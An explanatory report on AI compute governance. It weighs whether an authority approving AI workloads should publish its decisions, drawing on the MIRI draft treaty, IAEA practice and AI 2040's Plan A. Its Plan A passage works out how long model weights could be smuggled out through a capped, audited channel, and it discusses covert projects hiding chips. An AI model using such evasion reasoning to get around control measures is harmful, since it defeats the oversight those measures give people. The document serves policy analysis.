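# Publishing or withholding decisions on which AI workloads are approved and denied

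## What would be decided, and why publication is disputed

Pooled compute is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Owners of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, would keep them in declared, monitored facilities. Anyone who wanted to run a large computing job, or "workload", there would first need approval from a common authority. The authority would decide whether each workload may run and how much of that decision to publish. People who want to check the authority for favouritism need to see its decisions, but applicants, governments and safety specialists have reasons to keep parts of them confidential.

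No international authority approves or denies AI workloads today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before a training run, and only one would gather the chips into monitored facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who made that one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that the political will for it is lacking. Diplomacy has so far produced talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September 2026 that the United States and China would hold a first exchange by November. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet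 Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). How much an approving authority should publish is therefore a design question, and the nearest evidence within AI is what companies already disclose about their own models.

### The application, the answer and the record

A workload is either training or inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs. Scher and colleagues aim their controls mainly at training because it can create a capability that nobody had before, whereas inference uses a capability that already exists. They add that controls would have to cover inference too once a model exists whose use could cause catastrophe.

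Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. They measure speed in FLOP per second. Draft treaties that limit the size of training runs state their limits in FLOP. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and the software keeps it busy half of the time, a thousand such chips need about 23 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The same chips would need roughly three months for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Conversely, someone who knows the FLOP and the dates of a run can estimate how many chips the applicant used, and so what the run cost.

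Some of this information is easy for an authority to obtain. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies which rent out computing power can tell whether a workload is training or inference, and how much computation it has used, largely from non-confidential data they already hold. These companies cannot verify which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Other researchers are working on ways to check that a data centre runs only what its operator has declared. One paper on this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), explicitly leaves aside which workloads an authority should allow. That decision would depend heavily on what applicants say about their own plans.

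Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, offers the best available list of what such a statement could contain. He writes about companies that share information voluntarily, and nobody in his paper applies for permission, but an authority would want much the same things. His eight items are:

- the expected start and end dates of the training run;
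- the expected compute in FLOP;
- a description of the training data, e.g. whether it includes biological sequences;
- the capability and risk level that the company expects;
- how it will watch for surprises during training;
- where the chips are, who owns them and what powers them;
- the security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

An authority could approve the application, approve it with conditions, deny it or delay it. A condition might cap the FLOP, restrict the applicant to known training methods or require a pause for testing halfway through. A six-month delay may harm a company racing its competitors as much as a denial would, yet during that time the authority gives no decision and no reasons. A register that listed only finished decisions would omit delayed applications.

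The decision record would be the full file on one application. It would name the applicant and any customer the applicant acts for, and would contain the request, the dates on which the authority received and decided it, the technical assessment, the outcome with any conditions, and the reasons. The authority could publish a reason, such as "Expected capability exceeds the permitted level", without publishing the experts' technical assessment behind it.

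### The case for publication

The main argument for publication is that it would let outsiders compare decisions. If two companies request runs of the same size on similar data and only one receives approval, there may be a good reason, but an outsider who sees neither case cannot ask for it. Statistical tests would be needed to judge whether many such differences amount to favouritism. Belfield describes a related check on single applications. It relies on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. An application's dates, FLOP, data and expected capability should therefore be consistent, and a mismatch is a ground for further questions. With a public register, outsiders could make this check on applications that the authority had accepted.

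Publication also helps to correct errors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses independent evaluators who work inside an AI company and report on its safety practices. The company gets a limited period to point out factual mistakes before publication, but the evaluators keep control of the text. An approving authority could give applicants the same opportunity, which would require showing the record only to the applicant. But an applicant has no motive to report an error in its favour, and publication lets others find it. For example, a rival or an academic would have a motive to challenge a company's claim that it expects modest capabilities from an enormous training run.

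Finally, officials may take more care if they expect the public to read their decisions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study which found that employees tend to improve their performance when they anticipate an audit. This is thin support for a public register, because the study concerned employees and auditors, and a confidential auditor might have the same effect on officials. Publicity could even make officials too cautious, since an approved run that goes wrong would cause a scandal, while nobody would notice the loss of a useful run that was denied.

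### Three grounds for secrecy

Trade secrets are the most common objection. Suppose a register shows in March that a named company has approval for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP between April and July. A competitor can infer that a new model will probably follow in the autumn, estimate its performance from scaling laws, and work out its approximate cost. Belfield accepts that companies may regard dates and FLOP as sensitive for these reasons, and that competitors might change their own release plans in response. Much of this sensitivity disappears once the model is on sale. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues accordingly suggest that information about how a company's internal models relate to its public ones should go to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short delay. A short delay is less useful for training data, because a company may want to hide for years that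 it paid for exclusive data. Belfield also notes the allegation that openness about datasets would expose scraped copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. If so, claiming a trade secret would protect the company from legal liability rather than from competitors.

On national security, suppose a defence ministry's contractor applies for inference capacity to analyse satellite images. Even if the register doesn't mention the images, the contractor's name and a sudden tripling of its requested capacity in one week could be enough to alert a foreign intelligence service. Robert Trager of Oxford University, whose remarks appear in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), proposed that an international reporting system should collect only metadata where possible, to protect customers' confidentiality,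 and accepted that states might need exceptions for national security. Collecting only metadata would not protect the contractor, because the metadata is itself the secret, so the exceptions are needed too. However, they remove any applicant that obtains the defence label from the comparison. Some national security claims are also weak on the facts. Belfield considers the worry that naming the site of a training run would invite cyberattacks, and answers that the largest sites are increasingly obvious anyway and that satellite data often reveals their power supply.

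Outsiders most want an explanation when the authority denies an application, but that is also when an explanation can do the most harm. A carefully explained denial may contain a good deal of hazard information, which is technical detail that would help someone cause serious harm. For example, an applicant might find a training method that cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a seventh. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a 7.2-fold reduction for the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. The authority might deny the application because anyone with the method could reach a dangerous capability in a run too small to attract attention. If it then published the method's name and the reason for the denial, every reader would learn that experts had examined the method and believed that it works. Waiting a year to publish would do little good,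 since the method would still work. Similarly, if a denial identified which sequence data made a planned biology model dangerous, others would learn what to collect.

Rules for AI companies already recognise these grounds. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires developers to publish transparency documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. In commitment VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risks, except where this would create dangers or reveal business secrets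 out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the information they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* presented this exception as a limit on the promise. Belfield reads it as a demand for proportionality, which requires a company to weigh the commercial sensitivity of what it wants to withhold against the value of publishing it. Both readings are fair, but the clause does not specify who does the weighing, which in practice leaves it to the company. An approving authority could not leave that decision to applicants, because a favoured applicant could redact evidence of the favouritism.

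### Partial publication and tiers

An authority that does not want to publish everything still has several options, which differ more than they seem to. Suppose it decides forty applications in a year, twenty from companies based in its member states and twenty from companies elsewhere. It approves eighteen from the first group and twelve from the second.

If the authority publishes only totals, such as thirty approvals and ten denials, readers can follow demand but cannot detect bias. A list of approvals would show that members received more of them, but not whether members applied more often. A list of denials has the same gap, and it also exposes unsuccessful applicants to embarrassment. Readers need both lists to calculate that members succeeded 90% of the time and others 60%, and they would still need details of the requests to know whether the others had asked for riskier things. Publishing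 reasons without names would help future applicants learn what the authority will accept, but removing the names would conceal little. Heim and colleagues observe that oversight of the most advanced AI concerns a small set of customers. With so few customers, the size of a run may be enough to identify the company behind it.

The usual answer to this problem is tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of the same record. The public might see a summary, member states more, and auditors with security clearance the whole file. Belfield's paper in effect proposes two tiers, the public and "trusted actors" such as home governments.

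| Information before training | Objection to publishing it | Belfield's position |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Rivals learn release plans and costs | Weigh costs against benefits |
| Expected FLOP | Rivals learn performance and costs | Weigh costs against benefits |
| Training data | Loss of a competitive advantage | Weigh costs against benefits |
| Expected capability and risk | Rivals learn performance and costs | Weigh costs against benefits |
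| Monitoring during training | May point to cyber vulnerabilities | Publish with care |
| Site, owner, power source, capacity | Reveals costs; may invite attack | Weigh; full details to trusted actors only if publication adds risk |
| Security measures | Attackers learn of weaknesses | Public learns that security suffices; trusted actors get the details |
| Evaluators, their time and resources | Few; companies publish this later anyway | Little reason to withhold |

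For five of the eight items, Belfield concludes that someone must weigh the costs and benefits, but does not say which are greater. He is more definite about security, where the conclusion (the protection is sufficient) separates naturally from the details (how it works). Hazard information can perhaps be divided in the same way. Information about a product launch is harder to divide, because disclosing that a run will take place reveals most of it, so a delay is more useful than a second tier.

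California already operates a version of this for accidents. Companies report critical safety incidents to the state, which may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public has no right to them under the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The arrangement works within one country, where everyone in the upper tier answers to the same courts and voters. Between countries it is harder to say who counts as a trusted actor. An American company may be content to show its file to the US government, but that does not reassure the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and each would presumably distrust the other's sealed files too. An international authority would have to find auditors whom rival governments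 accept or publish more than any single government would.

Readers of the public tier also need to know what is missing from it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to state whether redactions affect their conclusions. They mention a precedent that fell short of this, in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a report on risks at several AI companies with some supporting context removed and without marking each gap. An approving authority could mark every gap and state whether the ground was trade secret, national security or hazard. Outsiders could then count how often each applicant benefited from each ground without seeing the redacted text.

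## Draft treaties that approve training runs without a public record

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a fifteen-article treaty under which an international authority could approve AI training. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft specifies in some detail what an applicant must submit before a training run, but it does not require the authority to publish its decision.

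### From application to signature

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the maximum. They calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100s, the chip the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The applicants would therefore include universities and small companies as well as large AI developers.

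Suppose Brazil has joined the treaty and one of its universities wants to train a Portuguese language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about nine days' work for 64 H100s. Brazil reports the planned run to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the treaty's technical staff. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff may examine the material at the training facility or through another secure arrangement, with an access log and safeguards against copying. They may ask for more documents, and they may deny the run if they don't get enough access to the data. They also agree in advance on small changes the university may make during training.

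An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, then decide whether to approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. If both approve, the run begins. The CTB may monitor it, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities. Inference jobs don't need this approval, though operators of monitored facilities may have to declare what their chips are doing.

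This procedure would leave little record of refusals. Only approvals have to be in writing, so an inspector can stop a run by not signing, and Article IV sets no deadline. The article lists inadequate access to data as a ground for denial and prohibits unlisted techniques, but it does not limit inspectors to those grounds. The university might learn that one signature was missing, but not why, or whether the inspector would eventually sign.

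Exemptions could also allow favouritism. The CTB may authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if its Director-General considers them safe and neither the United States nor China objects. A well-connected developer could therefore get permission for a run that the treaty forbids to everyone else, and the draft provides no public list of exemptions where competitors could see this.

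### Who learns of the decision

The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which supervises the CTB, and each can veto the CTB's decisions. Article IV requires the CTB to share what it knows about declared training runs with both governments, and Article X requires it to share everything it receives or generates, unfiltered.

The council may invite other states of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive material. Otherwise, the articles distribute information as follows.

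| Matter | United States and China | Other members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs (Articles IV and X) | Everything the CTB has | Only what they know of their own applications | Nothing |
| Checks on banned research (VIII and IX) | Reports to the council | A representative in the division that runs the checks | Nothing |
| Complaints (XI) | Every complaint | For the complaining state, a clarification and "appropriate" information | Nothing |
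| Sabotage or attack to stop a project (XII) | A public statement | A public statement | A public statement |
| Tests of trained models (XIII) | Everything the CTB has | Possibly a summary; details at the Director-General's discretion | Details at the Director-General's discretion |
| Amendments (XIV) | They adopt them | The text, its rationale and expected effects | Nothing |

The only firm duty to publish is in Article XII. A state that sabotages or bombs a data centre to prevent superintelligence must issue a public statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council must give the other members a rationale when it proposes an amendment, but an inspector who declines to sign for the Brazilian university does not have to explain the decision to anyone.

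MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the test details as secret by default, but under Article XIII the Director-General may release detailed information to members or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A suspicion of favouritism would hardly meet that condition. The article also would not cover a run that the inspectors had stopped, because it concerns tests of models that already exist.

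This arrangement keeps companies' trade secrets from the public but shares some of them with foreign governments. An American developer may object to a public register, but it probably objects more to the Chinese government reading its declarations. A Chinese developer would have the same objection to the US government. Article IV reduces this exposure a little by barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the facility, so the code and training data could stay there. The other government would still learn the size and purpose of the run and whatever the CTB's staff wrote about it.

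### The earlier version

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a different version of the treaty, which is almost certainly older. Shortly before the book came out in September 2025, a MIRI researcher presented treaty text in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and mentioned a forthcoming paper, which MIRI dates to November 2025. The paper also has refinements that the website's draft lacks, such as the list of permitted techniques and a memory limit in the definition of a chip cluster. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the two inspectors, and Scher and colleagues published the agreement again in conference proceedings in July 2026, so they presumably now prefer the November rules.

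In the website's version, an International Superintelligence Agency decides on applications, without separate American and Chinese signatures. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, the Brazilian university could begin training after 30 days if the agency had not responded. The agency may extend this period as often as it likes, but it must give notice, so Brazil would have a dated record of the delay. Brazil could appeal against an excessive delay to the Director or the Executive Council. The article includes no comparable appeal against a denial.

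The agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it decided that a run violated the treaty. It would then have to give every member enough information to judge whether there had been a violation. This would help members check an accusation against one of them but not an approval, because information about runs the agency considers lawful would stay confidential.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* spreads voting power much more widely than the later November draft. Its Executive Council would have fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. All members of the treaty would meet at least once a year to set overall policy, with one vote each. Exemptions from the training limits would need a two-thirds vote of the council. Smaller states could outvote the United States and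 China on such questions, though they would know less about individual runs than those two governments would under the November draft.

The website's confidentiality rule would forbid a public register, and perhaps even annual totals, but the November draft has no such prohibition. It requires the CTB to protect confidential information, but the CTB could decide to publish outcomes that contain none, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision.

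### The nuclear precedent

For the confidentiality rule, Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that sets out the standard content of its inspection agreements with states, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. Article X of the draft repeats much of this wording and adds security and state secrets. Scher and colleagues also quote the IAEA's founding statute, which forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work.

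The paragraph in INFCIRC/153 then bars the agency from publishing what inspectors learn or passing it to any state, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors as far as the agency's duties require. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection if the Board so decides and the states concerned agree. In practice, the Board receives a detailed report each year, and the public gets a shorter statement with the agency's conclusions about groups of states. The IAEA also publishes totals, and Scher and colleagues quote some of them, including more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

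They argue that confidentiality has not stopped the IAEA from issuing regular, detailed reports on developments in nuclear technology. That is true, but it doesn't answer the worry about favouritism, because such reports don't show how inspectors treated one applicant compared with another.

The IAEA is a weak precedent here because it does not decide which reactors may run. National regulators license reactors, and the IAEA checks what states declare. It publishes whether it found signs of cheating, which is the main thing readers need to know about an inspectorate. An authority that grants permissions must also show that it grants them evenly. When the IAEA keeps information from the public, 35 governments may still see it, whereas the draft treaty guarantees access to two.

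Most of the draft's other precedents for sharing information come from arms control between Washington and Moscow. The START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement in which the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic arms. It was reasonable to keep the locations secret from everyone else, since the treaty limited only the weapons of the states that received the information. Under the AI treaty, Brazil would accept limits on its own training runs but have no right to see how the same limits applied to others.

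### Reasons for confidentiality

Scher and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would rely on an international body's word, and expect each to insist on analyzing the evidence itself. This explains why the two governments should see everything. They justify withholding information from other states on the grounds that the treaty can respond faster if fewer states have to agree. That is a reason to limit who votes, but states without a vote could still receive information.

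The draft treaties also call for intelligence services to report suspected cheating to the CTB. The services will do so only if they trust the CTB not to expose their methods. States have given the IAEA useful satellite images and documents, for instance on Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. The need to protect intelligence methods is a good reason to keep accusations and their sources secret, but it has little bearing on applications that states submit themselves.

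Training data raises a more direct problem because it may contain medical records, personal details, bank data, classified material or trade secrets. Scher and colleagues designed the rules on supervised access to keep these from leaking, but that may be hard. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider having inspectors rerun part of a declared workload to confirm what it was. Both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak the details, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". But a register could record the outcome of an application without including any of its training data.

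Finally, the draft treats some knowledge as dangerous in itself. Article VIII prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer, and forbids member states to share or publish such research. A government that released a full explanation of why the inspectors had refused a new training method might break the treaty by doing so. Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. (The AI 2040 proposal would go the other way and publish nearly all frontier research.)

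These reasons justify withholding much of the decision record, but not the applicant's country, the rough size of the run, the dates or the outcome. The usual objections to publishing such details are weaker under this treaty than in today's market. The treaty bans the largest runs, so a register would reveal less about the next leading model. Approved runs may use only listed techniques, so an approval would reveal little about the method. For a refusal, the CTB could give "technique not on the list" as the ground without naming the technique. Military applicants would still be a difficulty.

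The omission may be an oversight. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, and these could include a duty to publish outcomes. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the treaty's powers for authoritarian ends and list transparency measures among the possible safeguards, but they don't specify any.

### Whether other states could detect bias

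Brazil would know how many applications it had filed, how long each had taken and which had failed. To judge whether it had been treated fairly, it would need the same figures for American and Chinese applicants. If all the states outside the council pooled their records, they could calculate their own success rate, but they couldn't compare it with the council members' rate, because only the United States and China have a right to see those files.

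The double signature gives some protection against bias, but mainly to the two states that provide the inspectors. If the American inspector blocks a Chinese company without good reason, China will know, and its own inspector can block the next American run. A state without an inspector, such as Brazil, cannot retaliate. The two governments might even tacitly agree to sign each other's applications promptly without hurrying over anyone else's. Both would gain from this, so neither would have much reason to report it.

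An outside state might still learn about a decision from a friendly council member. If the Chinese inspector refused a run in Japan, the American government would know and would probably tell the Japanese government, since the draft has no explicit rule on what the two council members may pass on. Japan would then depend on the American account of the case, and the American government would have no motive to tell Japan about refusals by its own inspector. A state without close ties to either council member would not learn about decisions this way.

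Brazil could also complain under Article XI by notifying the United States, for example, of its concern about the American inspector. The United States would have to acknowledge this within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that did not settle the complaint, Brazil could turn to the Executive Council, which may have the CTB collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself. Brazil would also struggle to identify a breach, because Article IV allows either inspector to withhold approval and does not limit the grounds.

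A CTB employee might reveal a pattern of unfair refusals. The draft gives unusually strong protection to whistleblowers who report treaty violations or activities that could cause human extinction, including asylum for them and their families. But an employee who reported refusals that were biased but within the inspectors' powers might not qualify. All members could raise the subject at the review conference, held every three years, but the council would not have to present any figures.

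How much a register would help depends partly on how many decisions it contains, which depends on the thresholds for approval. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four include prior approval. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both start licensing at 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times the approval threshold in the MIRI draft, and ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves the threshold open.

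MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained only about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A register for the Miotti or Aguirre proposal would have had very few entries, and readers could have guessed the company behind most of them even without names. The MIRI draft would bring in far more applicants, because a well-funded university laboratory could reach its approval threshold. A register for it would give outsiders more decisions to compare, and ordinary applicants would be harder to identify.

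Koopmanschap and Barten do not say whether anything would be published under the other three proposals. Their tables cover technical measures such as inspections, chip tracking and licensing, and have no category for whether decisions are published. They leave the authority's governance, including how it resolves disputes between member states, to separate research.

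## AI 2040's proposal to publish nearly all frontier research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) would open most frontier AI research to everyone. Like the MIRI draft, it relies on a deal between the United States and China, but the MIRI draft would give the two governments full information and the public almost none. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the two countries slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for an earlier scenario, AI 2027. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the new scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction. The group calls the recommended course Plan A, and a supplement on transparency sets out who should see what.

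Plan A has no common authority that approves workloads. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing. If one government disliked a line of research in another country, the two would discuss it and might agree on a ban. Replying to the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Kokotajlo called this arrangement relatively structureless. Beyond open research and mutual deterrence, countries would handle disputes case by case. The plan is therefore more useful for showing what outsiders could know about a workload than for showing how an authority should decide whether to approve it.

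### Four degrees of openness

Plan A sets three conditions that any option should meet. The US and Chinese governments must each be able to check how the other uses its chips without having to trust it. Even a state's hackers should be unable to steal a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone with a copy can run the model. The public must keep its access to the most advanced models, since people learn more about a model by using it than by reading its test results.

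| Option | Who sees the research | What leaves the research data centres | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks (team's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost at once | Algorithms, code, documentation, finished models | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary | Reports that both sides approve, finished models, the researchers themselves | About 47% |
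| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | Finished models | About 14% |
| Halt | Nobody, as large-scale research stops | Nothing new | Not applicable |

The team likens the halt to the MIRI proposal. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it might persuade world leaders to choose a halt.

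Algorithmic progress means better methods rather than more chips. The team describes its percentages as very rough best guesses and admits that it lacks security expertise. The estimates depend on the kind of progress one expects. A new architecture, the basic design of a model, is often simple enough for a researcher to memorise, so it can leak from any building that researchers are allowed to leave. An enormous dataset is much harder to smuggle out. The 67% figure presumably reflects this difference, with the remaining third mostly in data and other material that even the most open option would withhold.

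Closing the research to the public would reduce the estimated leak by only 20 percentage points, from two thirds to just under half. Reducing it to 14% would require researchers and auditors to stay inside the data centre without outside contact. If filtered transparency actually leaked 20%, secrecy would prevent much more leakage and the case for publishing everything would be weaker. The team has invited security experts to make their own forecasts.

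### The research campus and its three databases

Total research transparency, the team's preferred option, would start by physically separating research data centres, which would host training runs and experiments, from inference data centres, which would only run finished models. Technology companies would still own and operate the research centres, but several companies' centres would share a campus. US and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would make sure each company logged its activities there.

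The logs would go into two internal databases. The opaque one would hold model weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer), some datasets and some training settings. Nobody, including the company's own researchers, could look at its contents directly. The transparent one would hold the rest, such as code, prompts and AI models' written reasoning. Researchers on the campus could read it directly, but outsiders would have to request material. A third database, open to everyone, would record all the information that entered or left the campus, including what AI researchers did there and what members of the public requested.

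Suppose an academic in São Paulo suspects that a company has trained its model to favour one side in elections. She could have an AI search the transparent internal database and write a short report. She would bid for capacity to send out the report, and a copy would go into the public database with a record of her request. She could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on half-trained versions of the model, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

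The plan caps all outgoing information, including this material, at about 1 megabyte a second and allocates the capacity by continuous auction. The cap is mainly meant to protect model weights from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, so a thief would need the entire channel for about 11.6 days to send it out. During that time, the system would copy everything sent into a public database.

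Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing weights over the network would take decades. For a 1-terabyte model, this is right only if the thief can hide weights in no more than about a thousandth of the traffic. The theft would take 32 years at a thousandth of the traffic, but less than four months at a tenth. The hidden weights would also be in the public database, where anyone who knew how could decode them.

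The cap also limits what the public can learn. A megabyte holds roughly the text of a long novel, so code and research papers would get out easily, but most of the AIs' written reasoning would stay on the campus unless somebody paid to extract it. If each AI writes 100 words a second, 1 megabyte a second can carry the uncompressed output of fewer than 2,000 of them, and Alexander expects Plan A's workforce to number in the millions or billions. Whoever paid to extract reasoning would share it with everyone, including rivals, so companies might wait for others to pay. A small watchdog looking for favouritism might find the auction expensive.

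Most of the training data would also remain in the opaque database. A member of the team acknowledged this in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), and added that people would need help from AI systems to audit such data fully. Our academic in São Paulo could read the training code herself, but she would have to trust an AI's account of most of the training data.

### Privacy for customers

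Inference would be much more private. An inference data centre could run only models on an approved list. Customers could send in any request, but only verified outputs from those models could leave, so that nobody could use the connection to extract weights. The team sorts uses into three risk tiers:

- Extreme risk means AI models doing AI research. They would run on the research campus, under additional controls.
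- High risk covers building things in dangerous domains, such as robots or chip-making equipment, and dangerous research, e.g. on engineered pandemics. These models would run in inference data centres, which must log what they do.
- Lower risk covers everything else, including chatbots and most business use. The operator could keep no record of the conversation, although the model might still refuse a request and automatic filters would still look for misuse. Only models behind the frontier would qualify for this full privacy.

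Guards would physically carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk logs that operators had kept, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. But the same privacy would cover decisions about whom to serve. Suppose two vaccine companies ask to use a model for research on a dangerous virus, and the operator accepts only one. Safety researchers could read the log of the accepted company's work, but the rejected company would leave no log, and the plan has no register showing that both applied. The public could study how the model was trained without learning whom the operator had turned away, how long applicants had waited, or whether a favoured customer had got its work into a lower risk tier.

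Anyone may buy computing time on the research campus, so access would depend on price instead of permission, and officials would have fewer chances to favour one applicant over another. But the companies would own the machines, and the plan does not specify who would stop a company from refusing to sell to a rival, or whether the refusal would appear in the public database.

### Bad regulation against covert projects

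Open research would help covert projects, which are secret programmes that break the deal by using hidden chips. But AI 2040 judges bad regulation to be the greater danger, and closed research would make it harder for regulators to write good rules.

Regulators under Plan A would have to answer difficult technical questions, such as which capabilities are too dangerous, or whether to allow a new architecture that learns from less data but is easier to inspect. If only officials and AI companies knew the latest results, officials would have to take advice from the companies they regulate. Rival companies could review each other's work, and each would gain by exposing another's recklessness, but they would share an interest in opposing industry-wide rules, and the government would still choose the reviewers. If the research were public, anyone could look for mistakes in a safety case, the documented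 argument that a system is safe enough to build or use.

An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives some practical support for this. When METR prepared its report on risks at several AI companies, its staff had to connect every question to a specific risk in advance. They could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Because the companies could redact their answers, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material for months. Many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more colleagues. This is one organisation's experience, and a few hundred cleared experts might have raised the same points without any publication.

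AI 2040 also applies the argument to favouritism. Suppose a company complains that a regulator has banned its training method for political reasons. Both a corrupt regulator and an honest one would say that the method was unsafe, and today outsiders could hardly tell whether the complaint was true. Under total research transparency, they could compare the banned method with those the regulator had allowed. A register of outcomes alone wouldn't allow that comparison. The research databases would log experiments but still omit much of the regulator's side of the decision record, such as a telephone call from a minister.

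The low priority given to covert projects rests on estimates of how few chips they could hide. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the team's more detailed estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its part competently. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of secretly matching top human experts before 2040. The team estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal itself would collapse or seriously degrade by then.

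A thirtieth is still a lot of compute. The median estimate for a covert project, before allowing for detection, was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Together, these chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft normally allows, in well under an hour. The damage such a project could do would depend heavily on its methods, and total research transparency would make those methods public.

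### Objections and the team's replies

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario of how publication could help a covert project. Researchers come close to continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from little data. Companies and non-profits around the world notice and publicly debate whether to pursue it, although the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

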